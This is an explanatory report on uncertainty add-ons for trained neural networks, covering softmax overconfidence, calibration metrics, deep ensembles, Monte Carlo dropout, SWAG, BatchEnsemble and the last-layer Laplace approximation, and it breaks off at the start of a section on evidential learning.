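# Uncertainty add-ons for trained AI models: how they work and how they compare with built-in uncertainty

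## What an uncertainty add-on is

An uncertainty add-on is a method for estimating how likely a machine-learning model's answer is to be wrong. Engineers apply it to the training process or to the finished model, without changing the model's main design. The base model is the model that ordinary training produces without the add-on. Most base models return an answer for every input, even inputs unlike anything in their training data. The surrounding system therefore needs another signal to decide when to reject an answer, ask a person or fall back on a safer option.

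Suppose a hospital uses a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and sends a case to a doctor whenever the network's confidence falls below 80%. If the network labels a malignant lesion "benign" with 95% confidence, no doctor looks at it. The threshold worked as designed, but the 95% did not measure whether the network had learned enough to judge this lesion. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) open their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, with the same figure. They point out that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance, while a model that reports high uncertainty lets a person intervene in time.

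### Where the 95% comes from

To train a classifier, engineers collect inputs together with their correct answers (the labels) and choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label. An optimisation program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the average loss small. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, write that average as

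$$R_{emp}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,h(x_i)),$$

where $h$ is the network, $x_i$ an input and $y_i$ its label. Every term comes from the training data. The sum places no direct constraint on the output for an input unlike any $x_i$.

With $K$ classes, the network's last layer produces $K$ raw scores, or logits, $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

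$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

People read the largest $p_k$ as the network's confidence. It has the form of a probability, but it depends only on the differences between logits. In a two-class problem, logits of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 0.993, and so do logits of 2 and −3. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which can carry information about how familiar an input is.

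Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, give an example from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. A trained network gave its top class a softmax value of 1.0 on one image and 0.998 on another. It was right about the first image, but it ranked the true class of the second 27th. A score computed from the raw logits, $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, separated the two images, at 32.49 for the first and 14.08 for the second. They chose this pair as an illustration, but across the whole test set the score also tended to be lower for harder images.

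Training can also raise a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to what it knows. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already right. Higher confidence therefore still lowers the loss after a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) linked overconfidence to this effect, though they did not claim to have proved the cause. In one 110-layer network, test error fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while the loss on test data rose, because the network's probabilities became less trustworthy.

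*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows mathematically that ReLU networks are normally highly confident far from their training data, whatever the input shows. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so a network built from them is piecewise linear. Far enough out in almost any direction, the network behaves as a single linear function. The gap between the top logit and the others therefore keeps growing with distance, and the top class's softmax probability approaches 1.

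### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on both. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but no number of earlier flips will tell them how the coin will land. A softmax output of 0.5 for each answer does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

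The difference matters when a system can do something other than answer. If a scan is blurred, a sharper scan might help, but more training scans of the same quality will not help much. If the patient has a condition that was missing from the training set, a doctor should handle the case for now, though new training data could help later.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the features and the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when the model receives one measurement but separate cleanly when it receives two, so the second measurement removes uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows the dependence on the model, using a linear and a quadratic classifier that yield different uncertainty on the same toy data. If the true boundary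 is curved and a classifier can draw only straight lines, some error remains however much data it gets. That error looks aleatoric for this classifier, but it also looks epistemic because switching to a model that can draw curves removes it.

Some researchers object to the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" themselves. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two terms are used for several distinct mathematical quantities. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, adds the example of a chatbot that can ask a follow-up question. Uncertainty from missing information is irreducible if the chatbot must answer now and reducible if it may ask first. The post also cites a test of twelve methods by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked inputs in nearly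 the same order (rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999). A method that reports both estimates has therefore not necessarily separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The terms are still useful for stating which errors an engineer hopes to reduce, and how.

### Measuring an uncertainty score

A confidence score is calibrated when stated probability agrees with observed frequency. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. The evaluator sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

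$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC measures only how well uncertainty scores rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Evaluators also use it to test whether unfamiliar inputs get higher scores than familiar ones. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

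These measures can disagree sharply. For example, three imaginary systems might answer the same ten questions, get the same seven right and differ only in their confidence. The ECE column uses ten equal-width bins.

| System | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.278 | 0.271 | 1.0 |
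| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 1.0 |

System A gives every wrong answer lower confidence than every right one, but it is badly calibrated: its confidence averages almost 98%, and it is right 70% of the time. System B is perfectly calibrated but gives every answer the same confidence. With the hospital's 80% threshold, A lets all three errors through, B sends all ten cases to the doctor, and C sends only the three wrong ones. A threshold of 97% would make A send only those three as well, but finding that threshold would require labelled cases. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and separation, ranks B above A even though A's confidence scores contain far more usable information.

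Real models can be overconfident or underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt's calibration error came mostly from underconfidence on familiar images, whereas Guo and colleagues had found overconfidence in the networks of 2017. It is therefore no longer true as a general rule that neural networks are overconfident on familiar data.

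The choice of task matters at least as much as the choice of measure. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on an ImageNet classifier. A single ordinary network with no uncertainty method was highly competitive at rejecting likely errors among familiar images. Several methods clearly beat it at picking out images from other datasets, and much of the case for add-ons depends on that second task.

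### Three places to attach an add-on

An engineer who controls the training run can repeat it or add randomness to it, then see how much the predictions differ. Ensembles, which are several copies of a network trained from different random starts, and dropout, which switches off random units, both work this way. This route produces the weights during the run, so it needs the training data, the training code and enough computing power. Gillis and Trappenberg say an ensemble usually has five networks, which means the engineer has to train five times.

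Other add-ons attach to a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. They use its weights, gradients or internal activations, and usually also need some of the training data or similar labelled examples. For instance, Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, take a frozen network that approximates solutions to physics equations and fit a statistical model of its errors, using the network's internal features as input. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, warn that many strong methods can alter a frozen network's predictions, and they design theirs to leave those predictions exactly the same.

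The add-ons that require the least access to a model use only its inputs and outputs. They do not need its weights or access to the original training run, though many need a set of cases with known answers. Conformal prediction, which turns outputs into sets or intervals with a stated probability of containing the correct answer, can work this way. For language models, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes APRICOT, a separate model that predicts whether an answer is correct using only the question and the generated text.

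An outside add-on can use information that the base model throws away. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of image resolution. Knowing that a picture is low-resolution does not help a network recognise the object in it, so training tends to discard that fact, but low resolution is a good reason to doubt the network's answer.

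An add-on that sits outside the base model can be worse than an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even when it predicts errors better on ordinary ones. In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, Bramlage and Curio (2025) used a frozen base model that estimated distances in photographs of rooms. A second network predicted the size of the base model's errors from the photograph and the base model's output. On ordinary test photographs, its predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the actual error, compared with 0.40 for a five-network ensemble. But when they used the uncertainty scores to tell mirrored photographs from ordinary ones, the second network reached an AUROC of 0.79 and the ensemble 0.97. Adding altered images to the second network's training data improved its detection considerably, but someone must guess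 in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Add-ons and built-in uncertainty

Built-in uncertainty comes from the model's own architecture or learning rule, which the engineer chooses before training. The standard examples are Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights, and Gaussian processes, whose predictions become less certain farther from the training data. In practice, a method counts as an add-on if an engineer could adopt it without changing the existing model design.

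Whether dropout passes this test depends on how the model was trained. Many engineers use dropout during training to stop a network from memorising its examples, and normally turn it off afterwards. Leaving it on and running the same input several times gives an uncertainty estimate from a finished model. If the model was trained without dropout, the engineer must retrain it with dropout, and the method is then an add-on to the training run rather than to the finished model.

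Methods that replace the output layer are harder to classify. Gillis and Trappenberg describe SNGP, which replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers so that inputs far from the training data remain far from it in the network's internal representation. SNGP keeps most of the architecture, but the constraint must apply during training, so this report counts it as built-in. Fitting a distribution around the weights of an existing last layer requires no retraining, so it counts as an add-on.

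Fine-tuning a language model to state its confidence is another in-between case. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) places fine-tuning, which updates a limited number of parameters, between methods that leave the model unchanged and methods that train most of it. Fine-tuning keeps the architecture, but because it updates parameters, the model's answers may change along with its confidence.

### Why engineers choose add-ons

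Often the model already exists, and a team may have spent months testing it. With a new architecture, they would have to start again. Training a network to predict its answer and its uncertainty together can also make the answers worse, which Bramlage and Curio give as a reason engineers so often leave uncertainty out. A separate estimator fitted afterwards does not change the tested predictions.

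Add-ons also avoid the computation needed to retrain a model. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues note that their physics networks take a lot of computation to train even once, and that versions with built-in uncertainty take more. Sometimes an add-on is the only option. A company that uses a language model through a paid interface usually can't inspect the model's weights or retrain it, so the add-on has to work from the prompts the company sends and the answers it gets back.

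## Repeating or randomising the training run

A training run starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so a second run on the same data produces a network with different weights but usually about the same accuracy. Disagreement between such networks works as an uncertainty signal because the training data push them all towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but not on unfamiliar ones, where their answers often differ.

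### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard recipe:

1. Choose a loss that is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match the true ones. The usual classification loss already has this property.
2. Give $M$ copies of the network different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, in a different random order.
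4. Run each new input through all $M$ networks and average their probabilities:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x).$$

They recommend $M=5$. Engineers apply the same recipe to reward models, which score another model's outputs during training.

Older ensemble methods train each member on a different random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse and that random starts were enough. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, random starts are enough because a large network has many good solutions, and runs from different starts settle in different regions of weight space, separated by weights that give a high loss.

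On ImageNet, one network had an error rate of 22.2%, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%, so the first five networks gave most of the gain. In another test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Adding networks to the ensemble spread the average prediction more evenly over the ten digits, which is the right response to a letter. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Networks can therefore agree on an unfamiliar input, because they can all make the same mistake.

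Besides the extra training runs, an ensemble of five takes five times as much memory and computation to use. The extra computation is a particular problem in a car, which has to process camera images immediately on limited hardware. Meding, Bodin and colleagues, in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, run one member on each video frame and average over the frames. On sequences of 11 images of a traffic sign, this matched the accuracy of a full five-member ensemble with the computation of a single network, and it beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar signs. It still requires training five networks and keeping them in memory, and it doesn't work on single images. To avoid repeated training, Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, estimate from one trained model how its weights would have changed if some examples had counted for more and others for less.

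### Splitting total uncertainty into noise and disagreement

An averaged prediction of 50/50 can arise in two very different ways: every member may be unsure, or the members may be sure of opposite answers. To tell these apart, researchers use entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin 1 bit. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

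$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{mean member entropy}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Researchers usually read the mean member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement term is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, that is, how much knowing which member made a prediction reveals about it. With two members and two classes:

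| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three pairs average to 50/50, so the average alone doesn't show how they differ. The difference matters to an engineer choosing which inputs to pay experts to label. More labels would probably help with the 99/1 pair, since one member must be badly wrong, but they may do nothing for the 50/50 pair.

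The 70/30 pair shows a weakness of the split. Its members favour opposite classes, yet the disagreement is only 0.12 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar criticism by Wimmer and colleagues, that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when members give spread-out but different predictions. Some alternatives compare the members in pairs, but the best-known of these has no upper limit, so one member that gives a class almost zero probability can dominate the score.

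### Adding a variance output

A network that predicts a quantity, such as a distance, normally outputs a single number with no probabilities attached. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give it a second output. The first output, $\mu(x)$, is the predicted value and the second, $\sigma^2(x)$, is the variance of the true value around it. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is low when the true values are probable under the prediction:

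$$\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant}.$$

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises errors more when the variance is small. The network minimises the loss by predicting a variance close to its typical squared error on similar inputs.

Adding a variance output changes the last layer and the loss, so the network needs training or retraining, but it adds almost no computation in use. The predicted variance mostly measures noise. With a single set of weights, there are no differing predictions to compare, and on an unfamiliar input the predicted variance is itself an extrapolation that may be far too small.

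The network can also give hard examples a high variance early in training and then barely learn from them. This happens because the error on an example changes $\mu$ in proportion to $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, so the same error changes $\mu$ a hundred times less when the predicted variance is 100 than when it is 1. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a reweighted loss that corrects this.

With several such networks, the total variance splits in the same way as entropy:

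$$\operatorname{Var}[y\mid x]=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

If two ensemble members predict distances of 2 and 4 metres, each with a variance of 0.25, the noise term is 0.25, the disagreement term is 1 and the total is 1.25. Engineers often train networks without a variance output and use only the spread of their predictions. On a toy problem, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this gave worse uncertainty estimates than also learning the variance.

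### Sampling around one solution: dropout and SWAG

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, introduced Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on in use and so gets many versions of a network from one training run. The mean of the outputs from $T$ runs on the same input is the prediction. For a single predicted quantity, the variance is

$$\frac1T\sum_t \hat y_t^2-\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_t \hat y_t\Bigr)^2+\tau^{-1},$$

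where $\hat y_t$ is the output of run $t$ and $\tau^{-1}$ is a constant allowance for noise. For a network already trained with dropout, the only cost is in use: each answer takes $T$ times the computation, although the runs can happen in parallel.

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used them to predict a value far beyond the data. Ordinary dropout and Monte Carlo dropout both gave implausible values, but only Monte Carlo dropout indicated the uncertainty, with a wide range around its prediction.

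They justify the method by showing mathematically that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a type of Gaussian process. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that any sensible estimate of uncertainty about the weights has to depend on the training data, whereas engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that raising the rate to stop the network from memorising examples also changes how uncertain its predictions look.

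SWAG, short for Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian, uses the path that the weights take late in training. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and continue training with large steps, so that the weights keep moving around a good region instead of settling. They record the average weights $\bar\theta$, the variance of each weight, and the last $K$ departures from the running average, which show how weights move together. These define a Gaussian distribution, from which they draw new networks:

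$$\tilde\theta=\bar\theta+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2.$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the variances, the columns of $\hat D$ are the $K$ departures, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random normal numbers.

SWAG extends one training run and stores $K+2$ vectors, each with one entry per network weight. To make a prediction, the engineer draws several sets of weights, runs the input through the network with each set and averages the outputs. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals using averages over the training data, and the engineer must recalculate those averages for each set of weights.

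Dropout and SWAG both stay near one solution, which tends to make epistemic uncertainty too low. Suppose many curves fit the same four data points, and beyond the last point some rise and others fall. Separate training runs may find both kinds, but dropout or SWAG applied to a rising curve will mostly produce slightly different rising curves. The full variance combines differences around each solution with differences between solutions, and these methods miss most of the latter. Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG's Gaussian matched the loss well, but only around a single solution. Gillis and Trappenberg report that running SWAG on several independently trained networks closes much of the gap with deep ensembles, but this requires repeating the training, which is the main thing SWAG was meant to avoid.

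### Automating the changes: Capsa

Each of these methods requires different changes to the training code. Capsa, a framework from researchers at MIT and the company Themis AI (Lolla, Elistratov and colleagues, 2023), makes these changes automatically using "wrappers", which take a network and return a version that outputs both an answer and an estimate of risk. A wrapper first takes the network up to its last layer as a shared feature extractor. It then modifies the existing layers if the method needs it, adds any new parts, and changes the loss.

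| Wrapper | Changes to existing layers | Added parts | Loss | Uncertainty score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout | Dropout layers inserted | None | Unchanged | Variance over repeated runs |
| Variance output | Layer for the spread | None | NLL in regression | Predicted variance |
| Autoencoder | None | Decoder | Reconstruction loss added | Reconstruction error |
| Ensemble | None | Copies of the network | One loss per copy | Disagreement between copies |

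In the autoencoder wrapper, the feature extractor compresses the input, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs it from the compressed version. Reconstruction should be poor for inputs unlike the training data, so a large reconstruction error serves as a warning.

Several wrappers can share one feature extractor, which saves computation. Training then adjusts the shared layers for all the losses together, so the wrapped network's predictions can differ from the base model's. In an experiment on estimating depth from photographs, the test loss was 0.0027 for the unwrapped network, 0.0036 for the variance-output version and 0.0023 for the ensemble, although the variance-output result varied a lot between runs.

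Lolla and colleagues compared three wrappers on regression problems from UCI, a public collection of mostly small datasets. Each cell gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which depends only on the predictions, followed by the NLL, which also depends on the uncertainty estimates. Lower is better for both.

| Dataset | Dropout | Autoencoder | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 2.45 / 2.28 | 2.32 / 2.50 | 2.59 / 2.25 |
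| Power-Plant | 4.33 / 2.89 | 4.29 / 2.96 | 4.22 / 2.84 |
| Yacht | 1.54 / 2.40 | 1.42 / 2.64 | 1.39 / 1.04 |
| Concrete | 6.63 / 3.43 | 6.38 / 3.36 | 6.46 / 3.14 |
| Naval | 0.00 / 1.45 | 0.00 / −2.48 | 0.00 / −3.54 |
| Energy | 1.66 / 2.12 | 1.38 / 2.00 | 1.35 / 1.40 |
| Kin8nm | 0.09 / −0.97 | 0.08 / −0.91 | 0.07 / −1.26 |
| Protein | 4.56 / 4.45 | 4.36 / 3.35 | 4.30 / 2.72 |

The ensemble had the lowest NLL on all eight datasets. On Boston, however, its lead over dropout was within the margin of error, and its predictions were the least accurate of the three methods. Dropout and the autoencoder each had the lower NLL of the two on four datasets. The ensemble took roughly two to three times as long to train as dropout. On Kin8nm, training took 857 seconds for the ensemble, 440 for the autoencoder and 311 for dropout.

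Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found much the same in 2016, when their ensembles had a lower NLL than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of ten UCI datasets. Disagreement among the networks may not explain all of that advantage, because each network also learned a separate variance for each input, while the dropout method used one constant noise term.

Capsa is also a commercial product. MIT News' *Teaching AI models what they don't know* reports that Daniela Rus, Alexander Amini and Elaheh Ahmadi, who all co-wrote the paper, founded Themis AI in 2021. The paper refers readers to Capsa Pro for the full software. This commercial interest matters little for the UCI ranking, because a method from outside the company came first and earlier work supports the ranking. It matters more for the claim that combining the autoencoder with dropout beats every other epistemic method on depth estimation.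 In distinguishing outdoor driving scenes from indoor rooms, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.9988, compared with 0.9986 for dropout alone and 0.9989 for the ensemble. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, and the task was too easy to separate the methods. The benchmarks measure prediction quality but not the engineering time that Capsa saves.

### Ensembles that lose their diversity

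The cost of deep ensembles has led researchers to look for cheaper versions in which the members share most of their weights. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) introduced one of the best known. Each layer has one shared weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short vectors:

$$W_i=W\circ(r_i s_i^{\top}).$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate members need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. The hardware can also run all the BatchEnsemble members together.

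Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that the saving reduced the disagreement between the ensemble's members. They trained the same network design in four ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested calibration on ordinary and heavily corrupted photographs, and used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary photos | ECE, corrupted photos | AUROC, house numbers | Disagreement, house numbers |
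| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 | n/a |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.888 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's results were close to the single network's throughout, and its members hardly disagreed even on house numbers. Dropout improved calibration but not the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The deep ensemble did best on every measure in the table, but its confidence was still badly wrong on corrupted photographs, with an ECE of 0.206.

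In a simpler test on handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members gave nearly identical answers on familiar, altered and unfamiliar images, and that their weights pointed in almost the same direction. They also proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations open to a deep ensemble. The experiments are stronger evidence that the members are alike, because the proof still allows them to differ. For example, as *TabM* (2024) describes, starting the vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$ with random values of +1 and −1 gives members very different initial weights. Gillis and Trappenberg suggest that the training signal to the shared weights swamps the small differences between members.

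The result may not hold for larger networks. The original BatchEnsemble paper used wider and deeper networks, trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75, and reported larger gains. Zamyatin and colleagues think much of that gain came from the extra capacity, but the original work did not measure disagreement, so it cannot settle the question.

Separately trained networks may also disagree less as they grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a simpler case, in which trained networks are sorted into groups and the predictions within each group are averaged. Averages of larger groups lie closer together, just as the average heights of two large crowds differ less than the heights of two people. If each group contains $M$ independent networks, the variance between the group averages shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. The individual networks still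 disagree as much as before, but comparing the group averages misses the disagreement within each group. When Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers this way and used the disagreement between groups to detect unfamiliar images, detection slowly got worse as the groups grew.

Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In line with this, when he widened small digit classifiers and trained ten at each width, their disagreement fell on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly, so disagreement still ranked the inputs at least as well. Because disagreement fell overall, a rejection threshold kept from a narrower ensemble would be too high and too few inputs would be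 rejected, but choosing a new threshold might fix this.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by searching one wide digit classifier for ten smaller networks that were accurate and as different from each other as possible. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting images of clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction. A related method gave mixed results on large pretrained image classifiers. Kirsch notes that explanations other than internal averaging remain possible. His main experiments on width used small networks, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is uncertain.

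### How much of the advantage is calibration?

Deep ensembles owe part of their advantage to being compared with uncalibrated networks. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Rahaman and Thiery, who found that the advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated, and Ashukha and colleagues, who found that common measures on familiar data overstate the gains for the same reason.

Averaging the members' predictions never raises confidence above the members' average, and lowers it when they favour different classes. For example, if there are two classes and one member gives class A 90% while another gives class B 70%, their average confidence is 80%, but the averaged prediction gives A only 60%. If the members are overconfident, averaging helps correct this, but rescaling a single network's confidence using labelled examples can achieve a similar correction with much less computation.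 If the members are already calibrated, averaging can leave the ensemble underconfident, because its accuracy usually rises while its confidence falls. Meding and colleagues accordingly got better results from rescaling the ensemble as a whole than from calibrating each member first.

On ordinary photographs, Zamyatin and colleagues found an ECE of 0.034 for the single network and 0.007 for the ensemble. Rescaling could probably close much of that gap, but it cannot reproduce the disagreement between separately trained networks, which gives the ensemble extra information about unfamiliar inputs. In the same experiment, the ensemble was modestly better at detecting house numbers (0.924 against 0.893), and the 95% confidence intervals over five runs overlapped slightly.

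## Attaching uncertainty to a finished model

A team with one trained network and no budget to retrain it has no other networks to compare it with. An add-on therefore has to work from the frozen model's weights, the shape of the loss around those weights, and the model's features, which are the numbers its internal layers compute from each input.

### The last-layer Laplace approximation

Training produces one set of weights, but nearby sets would fit the data almost as well. The Laplace approximation estimates how far the weights could move before the fit became noticeably worse. It treats the trained weights as the peak of a Gaussian distribution and calculates the width from the curvature of the loss. The more steeply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction, the narrower the Gaussian is in that direction.

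The curvature matrix, or Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) therefore applies the approximation only to the last layer and holds all earlier layers at their trained values. The last layer is then a linear classifier on top of fixed features.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse the case of two classes, where the network has a single logit. Write $\phi$ for the features entering the last layer and $\mu$ for that layer's trained weights. The method then has three steps:

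1. Run the training data through the frozen network once and compute the covariance $\Sigma$ of the Gaussian. Its inverse is the curvature,
$$\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I,$$
where $p_i$ is the network's probability for training example $i$ and $\sigma_0^2$, the prior variance, is how widely each weight may vary before any data come in.
2. For a new input, compute the mean logit $m=\mu^{\top}\phi$ and its variance $v=\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi$.
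3. Shrink the logit according to its variance before turning it into a probability:
$$p\approx\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),\qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a mean logit of 4 and no variance, the confidence is about 98%, the same as the base model's. With a variance of 25, the divisor is about 3.3 and the confidence drops to about 77%.

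A variance of 25 can arise when an input has a feature that was absent from the training data. Suppose the prior variance is 1. A feature that equals 1 in 400 training examples, each with a predicted probability of 0.9, adds 36 to the curvature, which reduces the variance of its weight to about 0.03. A feature that is zero in every training example adds nothing, so its weight keeps a variance of 1. If that feature is 5 in a new input, it contributes $5^2\times1=25$ to $v$.

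The divisor is always positive, so the logit keeps its sign. With two classes, this means the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Kristiadi and colleagues contrast this with Monte Carlo dropout, which can change the predicted class.

The approximation also limits the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues had found far from the training data. Multiplying the features by a large number $\delta$ multiplies $m$ by $\delta$ and $v$ by $\delta^2$, so the ratio in step 3 approaches a constant. Starting from $m=4$ and $v=25$, the confidence never exceeds about 78%, however large $\delta$ gets. This limit can still be very high, and with $m=4$ and $v=1$ it is 99.8%. Raising the prior variance lowers confidence both far from the data and on familiar inputs, so engineers have to tune the variance. The proofs cover only two classes, and Kristiadi and colleagues rely on experiments for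 more classes.

Even the last layer can be too large for an exact calculation when there are many classes. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the layer has about two million weights and its Hessian has about four trillion entries, so software has to simplify the matrix. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reports that Laplace methods match other approximations of the distribution over weights, typically with much less computation. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to pretrained models that relate images to text.

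### Evidential learning

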